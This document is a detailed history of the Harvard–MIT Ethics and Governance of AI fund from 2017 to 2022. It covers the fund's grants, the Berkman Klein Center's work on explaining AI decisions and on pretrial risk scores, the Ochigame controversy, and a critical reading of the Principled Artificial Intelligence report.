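# Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and AI ethics and governance, 2017 to 2022

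## The 2017 fund and Harvard's part in it

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research center at Harvard University that studies how digital networks affect law, politics and public life. From 2017 to 2022, the Center and the MIT Media Lab jointly led the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a programme of research and grants funded by foundations and technology investors. In January 2020 the Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a report comparing 36 statements by governments, companies and other bodies on how people should develop, use and govern AI. The report described a growing consensus among the statements, a finding that others later disputed.

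The Center worked on internet law before it took up AI. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, co-founded it, and Urs Gasser, also of Harvard Law School, was its executive director when the Initiative began. The Center's earlier offshoots included Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. The Media Lab, which Joichi Ito directed until he resigned in 2019, mostly built things, such as wearable computers and a powered ankle prosthesis. The lab also ran the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it could not save everyone. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* put the number of responses at 2.5 million in 2017.

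In their joint proposal, the two institutions described a gap between the people who knew how to build AI systems and those who understood the systems' social and legal effects. They also described one between a small group of experts and a very large public that knew little about systems that would affect it. Pairing a law-oriented center with an engineering laboratory was meant to help with both.

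### What the funders saw in 2016

Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, list the events that formed its background. In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported significant racial bias in risk scores, which estimate how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to offend again. A driver died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot. Misinformation spread on social media around the British referendum on leaving the European Union and the American presidential election. In September 2016, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI to do research and recommend good practice.

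Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the donors, remembered "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all." Part of the worry was who would shape it. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs," and by that measure the large companies were well ahead of the universities. The Initiative's leaders wanted a counterweight to them. The Knight Foundation argued in its FAQ that two academic hosts could gather voices that an industry-led effort might not.

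The fund was meant as a counterweight to the technology industry, but its two largest donors had made their fortunes from LinkedIn and eBay. Critics later charged that industry had too much influence over this kind of research.

### The money

Omidyar Network and its partners announced the $27 million fund on 10 January 2017 (Omidyar Network, 2017). Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment company Raptor Group, each pledged $1 million.

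Etulain and colleagues count only $26 million raised: $10 million each from Hoffman and Luminate (an Omidyar organisation, listed in place of Omidyar Network), $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. They leave out Pallotta, whose pledge exactly matches the gap between the two totals. He was still listed as a donor when the first grants went out in 2017, but he was missing from the funders thanked in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's later *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge*. This suggests that his $1 million never arrived, though the two donor lists do not prove it.

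Of the $26 million, $23,325,884 went to 39 grantees working on 42 projects. Some of the remaining amount, about $2.7 million, presumably covered running costs such as the director's pay, administration and the evaluation. The Miami Foundation, a charity experienced in managing money for other organisations, kept the accounts.

### Who chose the grantees

Under the original plan, the three biggest donors and the two academic hosts would form a governing board and distribute the awards together. Four of the eight people on the fund's early list of principals came from the hosts: Zittrain and Gasser from the Center, and Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi from the Media Lab. The others were Hoffman, Omidyar, Knight's president Alberto Ibargüen and the law professor Danielle Citron.

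In October 2017 a steering committee took over advising on procedure and the choice of grantees. It had 18 members, of whom 6 could vote. The committee hired Tim Hwang as the Initiative's director, to oversee all the grants and coordinate project selection with the Center and the Media Lab. According to CNAS's short biography *Tim Hwang*, he had been Google's global public policy lead on artificial intelligence. The evaluators report that the process was supposed to reflect a "Silicon Valley mindset," which meant quick decisions with little formal procedure.

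The fund awarded money in three ways. It gave the Center and the Media Lab, as anchor institutions, annual grants for their own projects, the Center for three years and the Media Lab for two. It gave network grants to organisations that Hwang or the anchors already knew. It also ran an open competition on AI and the news.

| Route | Awards | Total | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor grants to the Center | 3 | $8,314,773 | 36% |
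| Anchor grants to the Media Lab | 2 | $6,167,663 | 26% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| News challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |

The two anchors together received $14,482,436, or 62% of everything the fund gave out. Their awards averaged about $2.9 million, roughly ten times the average network grant. Five smaller grants, totalling about $1.3 million, went to other parts of Harvard, including $700,000 for the Shorenstein Center's work on media manipulation. Including these grants, about two-thirds of the money went to two neighbouring universities.

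There is a reasonable case for this, because in 2017 the field was young, the donors wanted to move fast, and two large institutions could hire people and host fellows straight away. The drawback is that the largest recipients also helped find the other recipients, so an organisation that neither they nor Hwang knew had little chance of a grant outside the news challenge. Even that route was unavailable at first, because the fund had no plans for an open call.

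The challenge showed how many people had been outside the network. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News Open Challenge Launches!* (2018) invited entries from "anyone, anywhere" until 12 October 2018. (The evaluators date the call to 2019, when the winners were due.) More than 500 applications arrived, half of them from outside the United States, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Seven won grants of between $75,000 and $150,000. Among the winners, the Argentine fact-checkers at Chequeado investigated automated decisions in Latin America, the Indian group Tattle built tools for checking claims that circulate on WhatsApp, and Rochester Institute of Technology worked on detecting faked audio and video.

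A single network grant provided $750,000 in seed money for The Markup, a new outlet for data-driven reporting on technology. That equaled the total for the whole competition.

### Three areas of work and a spread of grantees

The first round of grants, in 2017, came to $7.6 million. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* gives the anchors' share as $5.9 million, for work on media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. These areas closely match the events of 2016: the two votes, ProPublica's reporting on risk scores, and the autopilot crash, respectively. The anchors also planned to work on problems common to all three areas, such as the global governance of AI and how automated systems can reinforce existing bias.

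The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative later renamed the areas on its website. Criminal justice became "AI and Justice" and expanded to include public administration, while autonomous vehicles became one example under "Autonomy and Interaction." The site described all three areas as "near-term" uses of machine learning. The Center's grants also paid for work that spanned several areas, and the evaluators list the project behind *Principled Artificial Intelligence* among its results.

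Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million of the first round. Some were included to extend the discussion beyond the United States. The Center and ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, hosted a three-day symposium on AI and inclusion, with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries. Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong ran workshops on how AI was developing in Asia. Access Now, a digital rights group, worked from Brussels on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which was about to take effect. Data & Society, in New York, studied the human labour behind supposedly automatic systems.

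AI Now, a research institute at New York University, eventually received $662,000. It studied bias, data collection and healthcare, and developed the algorithmic impact assessment, a procedure for public agencies to examine an automated system's likely effects. Cornell University received less, $166,714, but its grant may have mattered as much to the research field. The grant was for FAT ML, a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that had been attached to the main machine learning conferences. The organisers used the money to turn the workshop into a separate conference, now called ACM FAccT.

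Later grantees were more varied, and some went to court or lobbied. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union spent $500,000 on a campaign against government face surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which litigates over digital rights, used $235,000 to argue in criminal cases that defendants should be able to inspect the software used against them. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $300,000 and studied pretrial risk assessments, scores that help judges decide whether to jail an accused person before trial. Psychologists at the University of Regina in Canada ran experiments on why people share false news and how to reduce it.

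Academic institutions received 80% of the money. The evaluators count six grantees outside the United States, two each in South America, Britain and Asia, but their list omits Regina.

Their list of grants may also count one grant twice. It includes $400,000 for the University of Texas at Austin and $400,000 for Hwang, both for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on disinformation. The listed grants add up to about $340,000 more than the stated total, but counting the COGSEC money once brings the sum within about $60,000 of it.

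### Two grantees close to AI safety

Most of this work concerned harms that automated systems were already causing or would soon cause, whereas AI safety research deals largely with keeping much more capable systems under control. Two groups close to that field received $502,291 between them, about 2% of the total.

One was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which received $250,000. It began in 2018 inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021. In *Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) Annual Report*, Anderljung described its focus as the political challenges of "transformative AI," meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. GovAI's report on 2018 listed a paper on policy for superintelligent machines and a survey of when experts expected AI to exceed human performance. The fund was a minor backer compared with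 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

GovAI's job under the grant was to find out what experts and the general public thought about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which the fund and the foundation Good Ventures paid for. The survey found that 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%). Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27% for machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. More people expected such machines to be bad for humanity (34%) than good (26%), and 12% chose "extremely bad," an answer that included possible human extinction. Respondents trusted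 university researchers and the US military most to build AI, and Facebook least.

Etulain and colleagues wrote in 2022 that GovAI had received money for a public opinion survey but had not yet published it. The evaluators probably meant one of the later surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere that Zhang and Dafoe had said the fund's grant would also support, since the American survey had been out for three years. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues later published results for Europe and the United States in *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*, and found that 91% of respondents agreed that AI needs careful management.

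The expert surveys took longer. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Initiative partly funded, and 68% of them wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. A companion paper on machine learning researchers' predictions, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), credits the fund alongside Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of the Initiative's money therefore supported opinion research on questions that AI safety researchers cared about.

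The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge University, received $252,291 for work on interpretability, which means making an AI system's decisions understandable to people. The fund considered this urgent because the GDPR had raised the question of what explanation a company owes someone when a machine makes a decision about them. The grant paid for technical research and for workshops where lawyers and computer scientists discussed that question. The research included a 2018 paper by Tameem Adel, Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller on finding interpretable representations, which are descriptions of data inside a model that people can understand.

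Safety researchers can use the same interpretability techniques to check what a system is doing before it fails. The University of Cambridge's *AI trust & transparency*, which describes the Leverhulme Centre's wider work, lists interpretability alongside efforts to guarantee that AI performs well in situations unlike its training, and to let a system detect when its surroundings have changed too much for it to be reliable.

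## Legal research and the Assembly fellowship

The Center had its own group working on the question the GDPR had raised about explaining automated decisions. Its members, Harvard lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, met more than a dozen times to work out when American law requires people to explain their decisions and whether AI systems could do the same. The group concluded in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) that AI systems mostly could.

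### When the law wants an explanation

American law is inconsistent about when people must give reasons for their decisions. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain its verdict. Divorcing couples once had to prove that a spouse had done something wrong, but no state requires this now. A manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone has to pay, regardless of its reasons for the design.

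The group found that most demands for an explanation met three conditions: the decision affected someone other than the person who made it; knowing about a mistake would be useful, usually because the injured person could get compensation; and there was some reason to suspect a mistake. These conditions are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify a demand even when there is little reason to suspect a mistake.

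What counts as an explanation varies much less. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define it as a description, in terms people can understand, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the outcome?
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same?

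None of them requires looking inside the system. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. An examiner can resubmit the same application with one detail altered, such as income, and see whether the decision changes. Repeating this for other details shows what mattered in this one case, which computer scientists call a local explanation. The explanation should also remain accurate when circumstances change, a property the paper calls counterfactual faithfulness. If the bank says it refused the loan because of low income, and the applicant's income then rises, the software should approve the loan.

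Both ideas can be measured. The AI system turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*. A separate explanation system supplies a simple, readable rule that predicts *ỹ* from the same input. The rule is faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for *x* and for small changes to *x*. Anyone can count how often the two predictions agree, so a regulator could demand faithful explanations for a set share of cases, or only in certain contexts.

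This is why the group thought that companies could keep their trade secrets. If changing only the applicant's race changes the decision, that is enough for legal purposes, and it is up to the company to find out whether bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible.

The loan example is an easy case. If the software never receives the applicant's race, nobody can switch it to see whether the decision changes, and the software may still work out race from something like shopping habits. The group came to the awkward conclusion that designers have to collect data on race to show that a system does not discriminate by race, under rules that stop them from using the data for anything else. They also need to store the inputs to each decision. A company could keep its model closed, but outsiders may need some access to its records to check that it has stored these inputs. A factor that nobody thought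 of until the lawsuit is harder still to test, because the system has no examples from which to learn it.

The group recommended that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to do so. This would stop companies from using their software to avoid accountability. Requiring much more could burden small firms and push everyone towards systems that are easier to explain but less accurate. In some cases, statistics on a system's overall record would be more useful than explanations, though they cannot show whether a particular applicant was wronged.

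### Pretrial scores

By 2017 a quarter of Americans lived in places that used pretrial risk assessments, up from a tenth four years earlier. Many reformers saw these assessments as a replacement for cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. On 27 October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would have made such a tool compulsory. Within two weeks, eleven Harvard and MIT researchers, including Zittrain, Gasser and Ito, wrote to the legislature. The Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice* (2018) describes work on government use of algorithms.

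In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017) wrote that the tools "may have a place" and could sometimes improve on the status quo, but they were concerned that the bill spent only one sentence on bias. They wanted the state to study the matter first and then require regular checks of the scores against what defendants did, with error rates broken down by race and gender. They also wanted different risks treated separately, since a defendant who may miss a hearing because of mental illness poses a different problem from one who may commit a violent crime. They pointed out that the threshold for "high risk" is a policy choice. They also warned against private vendors, citing towns that bought electronic voting machines after the 2000 election and could not get out of the contracts.

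A month later, five of the signers went further in *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), arguing that the debate over whether the scores were accurate or fair had overlooked their purpose. In the 1920s, risk assessments were clinical evaluations that aimed to find a treatment for the offender. Versions from the 1970s relied on regression, a statistical method for finding variables associated with an outcome. It favoured facts such as age and criminal record, which predict rearrest well but can't be changed. Later tools added factors people can change, such as employment and drug use, but still used regression.

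But a variable can predict rearrest without causing it. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Prins and Reich, in which heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more rearrests and makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest, and a court that relies on the score may try to treat it. The treatment will not reduce rearrests, because the policing causes both them and the resentment.

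To find out what works, researchers have to change something and observe the result. They can randomly assign some defendants to a type of therapy or supervision and compare them with the rest. Where a trial is impractical or unethical, they can compare similar people who happened to receive different treatment. Machine learning would have the smaller role of suggesting factors to test. Medicine already works this way, but a large survey of criminal justice programmes found that only 16% had been tested in a randomised experiment.

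The argument is strong on treatment but weaker on the bail hearing. A judge must decide at the hearing whether to release someone, which involves guessing what that person will do, with or without a risk score. The paper responds that bail is itself a bad intervention, since high bail often means jail and seems to increase later offending. It concludes that judges should ask which conditions of release would lower the risk. But comparing those conditions also requires prediction, though of a more useful kind, because the judge must estimate what a defendant would do under each.

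By 2019 the group no longer wanted to improve the tools. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) told a commission of the Illinois Supreme Court that the problems "cannot be resolved with technical fixes" and recommended other reforms. Eighteen people, including Zittrain and Ito, signed that copy. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle reported a total of 27 signatories in a Media Lab post of the same title.

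They argued that arrest records measure what the police do. They noted that Black Americans at age 27 were 235% more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana, despite similar rates of use. They also argued that violence before trial is so rare that it is very hard to predict. Of the people whom one common tool, the Public Safety Assessment, flagged for violence, 92% had no arrest for a violent crime while awaiting trial, so a judge who takes the flag to mean "probably violent" will usually be wrong.

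The statement also claimed that no existing tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Its own figures do not quite support that, since 8% of people with a flag had such an arrest, compared with 2% of people without a flag. This fourfold difference is informative, even if an 8% risk is a poor reason to jail someone. Other researchers defended the tools, including Garrett and Rudin in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*.

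### Did the research change any laws?

The outcome in Massachusetts was roughly what the researchers wanted. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the final law assigned a 19-member commission to study the bail system further. The commission published its *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) on December 31. According to WGBH's *State Commission Recommends Keeping Cash Bail in Massachusetts at Least for Now* (2020), the commission did not recommend risk assessment tools and concluded that they carry a high risk of racial bias.

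It is less clear whether the letter influenced this. Etulain and colleagues report that legislators modified the bill in line with the researchers' advice, but their evidence comes from the people who wrote the letter, through the Center's and the Media Lab's own reports and an interview with Ito. State senator Will Brownsberger, who helped negotiate the law, says in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, on his website, that its bail provisions ended up much closer to the House's bill than to the Senate's. The state's highest court had also ruled in August 2017 that judges must consider what a defendant can afford, which may have influenced legislators. The House was still considering its own bill when the letter arrived, so the letter could have had an effect too.

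The Center made a similar claim for its work on "information fiduciaries", the idea that internet companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. It reported that several national legislators, whom it did not name, had put the concept into bills. In this case there is at least one piece of outside evidence. Press coverage of the Data Care Act, which senators proposed in 2018 and again in 2021, noted that its sponsor had previously cited Zittrain.

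### Ochigame's charge

Rodrigo Ochigame, a doctoral student at MIT, also signed the Illinois statement. He had worked in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months when Ito apologised in August 2019 for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking of girls. Ochigame left at once. Epstein had given to the Media Lab and to Ito's private venture funds after pleading guilty to a child prostitution charge in Florida, and The New Yorker then revealed that Ito had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. Ito resigned from MIT, from a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and from several boards, including the Knight Foundation's. He had therefore headed one of the fund's anchor institutions while sitting on the board of one of its donors.

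That December, in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame extended his criticism well beyond Ito, writing that talk of "ethical AI" helped Silicon Valley in its effort to keep binding legal limits off its controversial products. In his view, technology companies can accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, but they oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. He argued that research on making algorithms "fair" helps them claim that adjustments are enough. His example was facial recognition, which four cities had banned by then, while Microsoft lobbied for laws that would only require tests for bias.

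Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded and the Media Lab had joined. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement on S.B. 10, a California measure that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk assessments. Ochigame's group thought courts should not use the tools at all, but the Partnership's draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. One of his colleagues complained in an email that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ito privately agreed, telling the hedge fund manager David Siegel that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say". Ochigame and others urged Ito to quit the Partnership, but the Media Lab remained a member.

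The staff responded to the criticism by adding that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without an individual hearing. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* took that position as a general principle, but allowed that courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically. The Partnership on AI said that S.B. 10 had prompted the report and that the report did not represent the views of any specific member. The report fell short of endorsing the tools, and also of the outright rejection that Ochigame's group wanted.

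Ito and Mustafa Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had co-chaired the Partnership. Ochigame wrote that Suleyman and Ito had discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

The emails make a good case against the Partnership, and Access Now, another of the fund's grantees, later came to a similar view. It resigned from the Partnership in 2020, saying that it had found no change in the member companies' attitudes. The case against academic AI ethics as a whole is weaker, because it rests largely on who paid whom. There is very little evidence against the Center in particular beyond its part in running the fund. Ochigame's own group is also a problem for his argument, because it worked inside one of the two anchor institutions and, with the support of Ito and Zittrain, told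 courts to abandon a technology altogether.

Ochigame answered part of this by pointing out that none of the big companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, so they had little to lose by making concessions. Facial recognition, which they did sell, would be the better test. But the fund also paid for the American Civil Liberties Union's campaign against face surveillance in Massachusetts, which Etulain and colleagues say contributed to eight local bans. A fund designed to prevent binding law would hardly have paid for that. His more modest claim, that companies found this research useful whatever the researchers intended, is more convincing. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the essay three years later in *Economies of Virtue*.

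### Assembly

Zittrain and Ito led the Assembly fellowship together. It deliberately brought in engineers and product managers from companies and put them in small teams with regulatory staff and academics. The first fellows, in 2017, worked on digital security. The next two groups, in 2018 and 2019, worked on AI, and the 2020 group worked on disinformation. In 2021, five earlier teams returned to take their projects further. The Center then absorbed Assembly into its new Institute for Rebooting Social Media, which was recruiting fellows in 2022.

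Some Assembly fellows changed careers as a result of the fellowship. One 2019 participant became a full-time ethicist at their company. Another fellow, Ania Calderon, credited the programme with leading her to become managing director of Data & Society.

The 2019 fellows' projects included AI Blindspot, a set of cards that prompts teams to look for oversights as they plan, build and launch an AI system. The cards cover questions such as whether the training data represent the people affected and whether those people can contest a decision.

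*The Dataset Nutrition Label*, from 2018, was more technical. It proposes a label for datasets, like the one on packaged food, so that developers can see what is in the data before they build a model. In a small survey by Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for checking data beforehand. People usually notice a bias only once the model is in use, when it may already have done harm.

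The team tried the Label on Dollars for Docs, a database that ProPublica compiled from government records. The database lists payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The Label has seven modules, which range from simple description to statistical modelling.

| Module | What it shows | In the Dollars for Docs prototype |
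|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File size, licence, share of missing entries | Basic facts about the payments file (the only compulsory module) |
| Provenance | Where the data came from, and whom to contact | The US Medicare agency, by way of ProPublica |
| Variables | What each column means | Descriptions of columns such as the product's name |
| Statistics | How often each value occurs | In a 500-row sample, the drug Xarelto appears most often and Aciphex least |
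| Pair plots | How two columns relate | California and New York stand out for spending, so an analyst should adjust for population |
| Probabilistic model | Artificial data from a model of the real data | Estimates of how likely a rarely listed drug is to attract payments in each state |
| Ground truth correlations | How the data relate to a trusted outside source | Against the 2010 census, payments rise slightly with the white share of a zip code and fall slightly in rural ones |

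A person has to write the first three modules, but software can generate most of the others. The last module deals with the difficulty that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had run into. The payments file has no column for race, so nobody could check it directly for racial patterns, but it does have zip codes, and the census gives the racial makeup of each one. A developer who sees a strong correlation there knows that a model could learn race through geography.

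Holland and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype handled only small tables of data and that the outside source might be biased. A Label might also fail to prompt the right question, so a less obvious stand-in for race could go undetected. They had not yet tested whether developers with a Label build better models than developers without one, so the benefits they listed were predictions.

The team later rebuilt the Label around intended uses, with alerts about known problems and the uses they affect. The work grew into an organisation, the Data Nutrition Project, which received its own grant from the fund. The project worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, to examine the major datasets used in dermatology. Kasia Chmielinski, one of the Label's creators, told Etulain and colleagues that none of the datasets the team assessed was representative in skin colour.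 A part-time team was still running the project in 2022.

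## How the Principled Artificial Intelligence report was made and what it found

Jessica Fjeld was a lawyer at the Center who helped run the Cyberlaw Clinic, which gives free legal help on technology and social justice. In early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day. She kept them "in a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts," she recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*. She kept noticing the same vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents were, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick."

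Some of the documents were about ethics and others drew on human rights law. Several of Fjeld's colleagues were already studying AI and human rights, with sponsorship from the Canadian government. In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) proposed first working out how an institution affected people's rights before AI arrived, then looking at what AI changed. Without the first step, people could easily blame software for an injustice that courts or banks had been committing for decades. The team applied the method to six uses of AI: risk scores in criminal justice, credit scores, medical diagnosis, online content moderation, hiring and essay marking. They left out self-driving cars and autonomous weapons because others had studied them more, and artificial general intelligence because they wanted systems that were in use or nearly so.

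Vivek Krishnamurthy, a co-author, said in Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights* that every use of AI the team studied helped some people and harmed others, often with respect to the same right. On criminal justice, Raso and colleagues cited a study suggesting that New York City could use machine learning to hold 40% fewer people before trial with no rise in crime. They also cited ProPublica's finding that one common tool wrongly rated 45% of Black offenders who did not reoffend as high risk, compared with 23% of comparable white offenders. The team relied on desk research because companies kept the details of their systems secret, so its conclusions are informed guesses about likely effects.

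Hannah Hilligoss worked on both projects. In *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project*, published on 7 June 2019, Hilligoss (2019) presented a draft chart that set 32 principles documents side by side. The team had collected up to 80 pieces of information about each document, including its author, date and intended audience. The draft already had all eight themes of the final report. Hilligoss promised the finished chart, the data and a paper for that summer, but the paper did not appear until January 2020, by which time the sample had grown to 36 documents.

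### Choosing the documents

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) defined a principles document as a declaration of how people ought to develop, use and govern AI in general. A document could qualify under any title, including "charter" or "tenets", but a study that only described AI could not, because it recommended nothing. The team did not read "in general" strictly enough to exclude statements about a single use of AI, since the sample includes Singapore's principles for its financial sector and a European charter on AI in the courts.

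The 36 documents came from governments, international organisations, companies, advocacy groups and coalitions of these. They included the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which Ochigame had attacked a month before the report appeared. The team used purposive sampling, choosing documents for variety and favouring especially visible or influential ones. This made sense for a chart readable at a glance, but it means that the report's percentages describe these 36 documents and can't be generalised to other sets of AI principles. McAlee, in *Ethics in Action Panel*, cites a United Nations count of more than 160 sets.

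The documents were in five languages, and none came from Africa. At the panel McAlee describes, Fjeld said the team had tried for geographic diversity, but organisations from North America and Europe still dominated, followed by East Asia. She said that "vast regions of the world that are likely to be highly impacted by ..." were poorly represented. This may be partly because organisations in those regions had published fewer such documents, but the preference for visible ones would have widened the gap.

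### Coding them

To compare the documents, the team made a list of principles to look for in each one. They settled on 47 after reading about twenty documents, mostly from the United States and the European Union, and then sorted the principles into eight themes.

Fixing the list keeps the comparison consistent, because every document is checked for the same principles, but it leaves no category for a new idea in a later document. Japan's government, for example, included a principle of fair competition in its 2019 document. It warned that a country or company with a dominant position in AI must not use that position to collect data unfairly, and that AI should not concentrate wealth and influence in a few hands. None of the 47 principles is about market power. The closest is probably "access to technology," which concerns who gets to use AI and has little to do with who controls it.

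The early documents shaped the list in other ways too. Three of the eight privacy principles are also rights in the GDPR: the rights to correct data about oneself, to have it erased, and to restrict how others process it. A document from a country with a different legal tradition could emphasize privacy and still match few of the principles. If ten of the first twenty documents had come from Africa and Latin America, the list might have had a ninth theme. Once the list was fixed, later documents could show how widely the existing themes had spread but could not add a new one.

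Individual members of the team coded the documents by hand, reading each one and marking the principles it contained. Many of these decisions required judgement. A sentence such as "people should be able to question what an AI system decides" might count as an ability to appeal, explainability, or both. Researchers who do this kind of work often have two people code the same documents separately and report how often they agree. Fjeld and colleagues gave no such figure, so it is hard to know how much the percentages depend on who coded the documents.

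One of two signs that the coding was somewhat unstable is the figure for the right to erasure. The report puts it at 6% of documents, or two of 36, but the accompanying text discusses four, which would be 11%. Perhaps two of the four only nearly qualified, or perhaps the figure is wrong.

The share of documents that mention human rights rose between the draft and the final report. In the draft, Hilligoss put it at "just under half" of 32, so at most 15 documents. The final report put it at 64% of 36, which is 23. The four extra documents could have raised the total only to 19, so the team must have recoded some of the original documents or replaced them with others. Revising a draft is normal, and the second reading may well have been more careful. Still, the share changed a lot in seven months, given that whether a document mentions human rights should be among the easiest things to code.

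### The eight themes

The table gives the share of documents that touched on each theme, along with the number of principles in it.

| Theme | Share of documents | Principles in the theme | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 100% | 6 | Preventing bias, representative data |
| Privacy | 97% | 8 | Consent, right to erasure |
| Accountability | 97% | 10 | Impact assessments, ability to appeal |
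| Transparency and explainability | 94% | 8 | Telling people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Safety and security | 81% | 4 | Safety, predictability |
| Professional responsibility | 78% | 5 | Accuracy, consideration of long-term effects |
| Human control of technology | 69% | 3 | Human review of automated decisions, opting out of them |
| Promotion of human values | 69% | 3 | Access to technology, benefit to society |

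On average, a document covered almost seven of the eight themes. Fjeld highlighted this result among her main takeaways in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI be virtuous* (2020), noting "such a convergence around general themes" among documents from companies, governments and advocacy groups.

But the numbers depend heavily on the counting rule, under which a theme was present in a document if any one of its principles was. Accountability has ten principles, so a document could qualify in ten ways. One of the ten is environmental responsibility, so a company document whose only commitment under this theme was to save electricity when training models would have counted as supporting accountability.

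What happens to accountability when the principles are counted separately?

| What the team looked for | Share | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Any accountability principle | 97% | 35 |
| Impact assessments | 53% | 19 |
| Ability to appeal | 22% | 8 |
| Remedy for an automated decision | 11% | 4 |

Impact assessments usually take place before anyone uses a system. An ability to appeal lets a person challenge a decision the system has made about them, and a remedy puts things right if the decision was wrong. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software needs both an appeal and a remedy. Nearly all the documents covered accountability, but of the 35 that did, 27 included no ability to appeal and 31 included no remedy.

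The same rule affects the ranking of the themes. The four themes with six or more principles all scored at least 94%, while none of the themes with five or fewer scored above 81%. This may be partly because the team found more separate principles in subjects that the documents discussed at length. Either way, the shares are a poor guide to how much each theme mattered to the people who wrote the documents. Human control has only three principles, so its 69% is weak evidence that they cared less about it than about privacy.

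Fjeld and colleagues gave figures for the individual principles as well as the themes, and most of their text is about how the documents differ. Under fairness, for example, "inclusiveness in design" could mean hiring a more varied team of engineers or giving the public a say in which systems get built. A company could hire a more varied team without giving up any control over its products, but giving the public a say would take some decisions out of its hands.

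Although 23 of the documents mention human rights, only five use them as their overall framework. A passing reference in a preamble was enough to count as a mention. Fjeld and colleagues thought human rights law could help with a problem that most of the documents leave open, because courts and other bodies have long experience deciding what a word like "privacy" requires in a particular case and what to do when two rights conflict.

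### Safety and the long term

The report treats safety mainly as a matter of whether a system works as intended and avoids unintended harm, and security as resistance to outside threats such as hackers. The theme's other two principles are predictability and "security by design." These requirements are sensible for a medical device or a warehouse robot. They also apply to much more powerful systems, but we can't tell from the 81% figure how many authors had such systems in mind.

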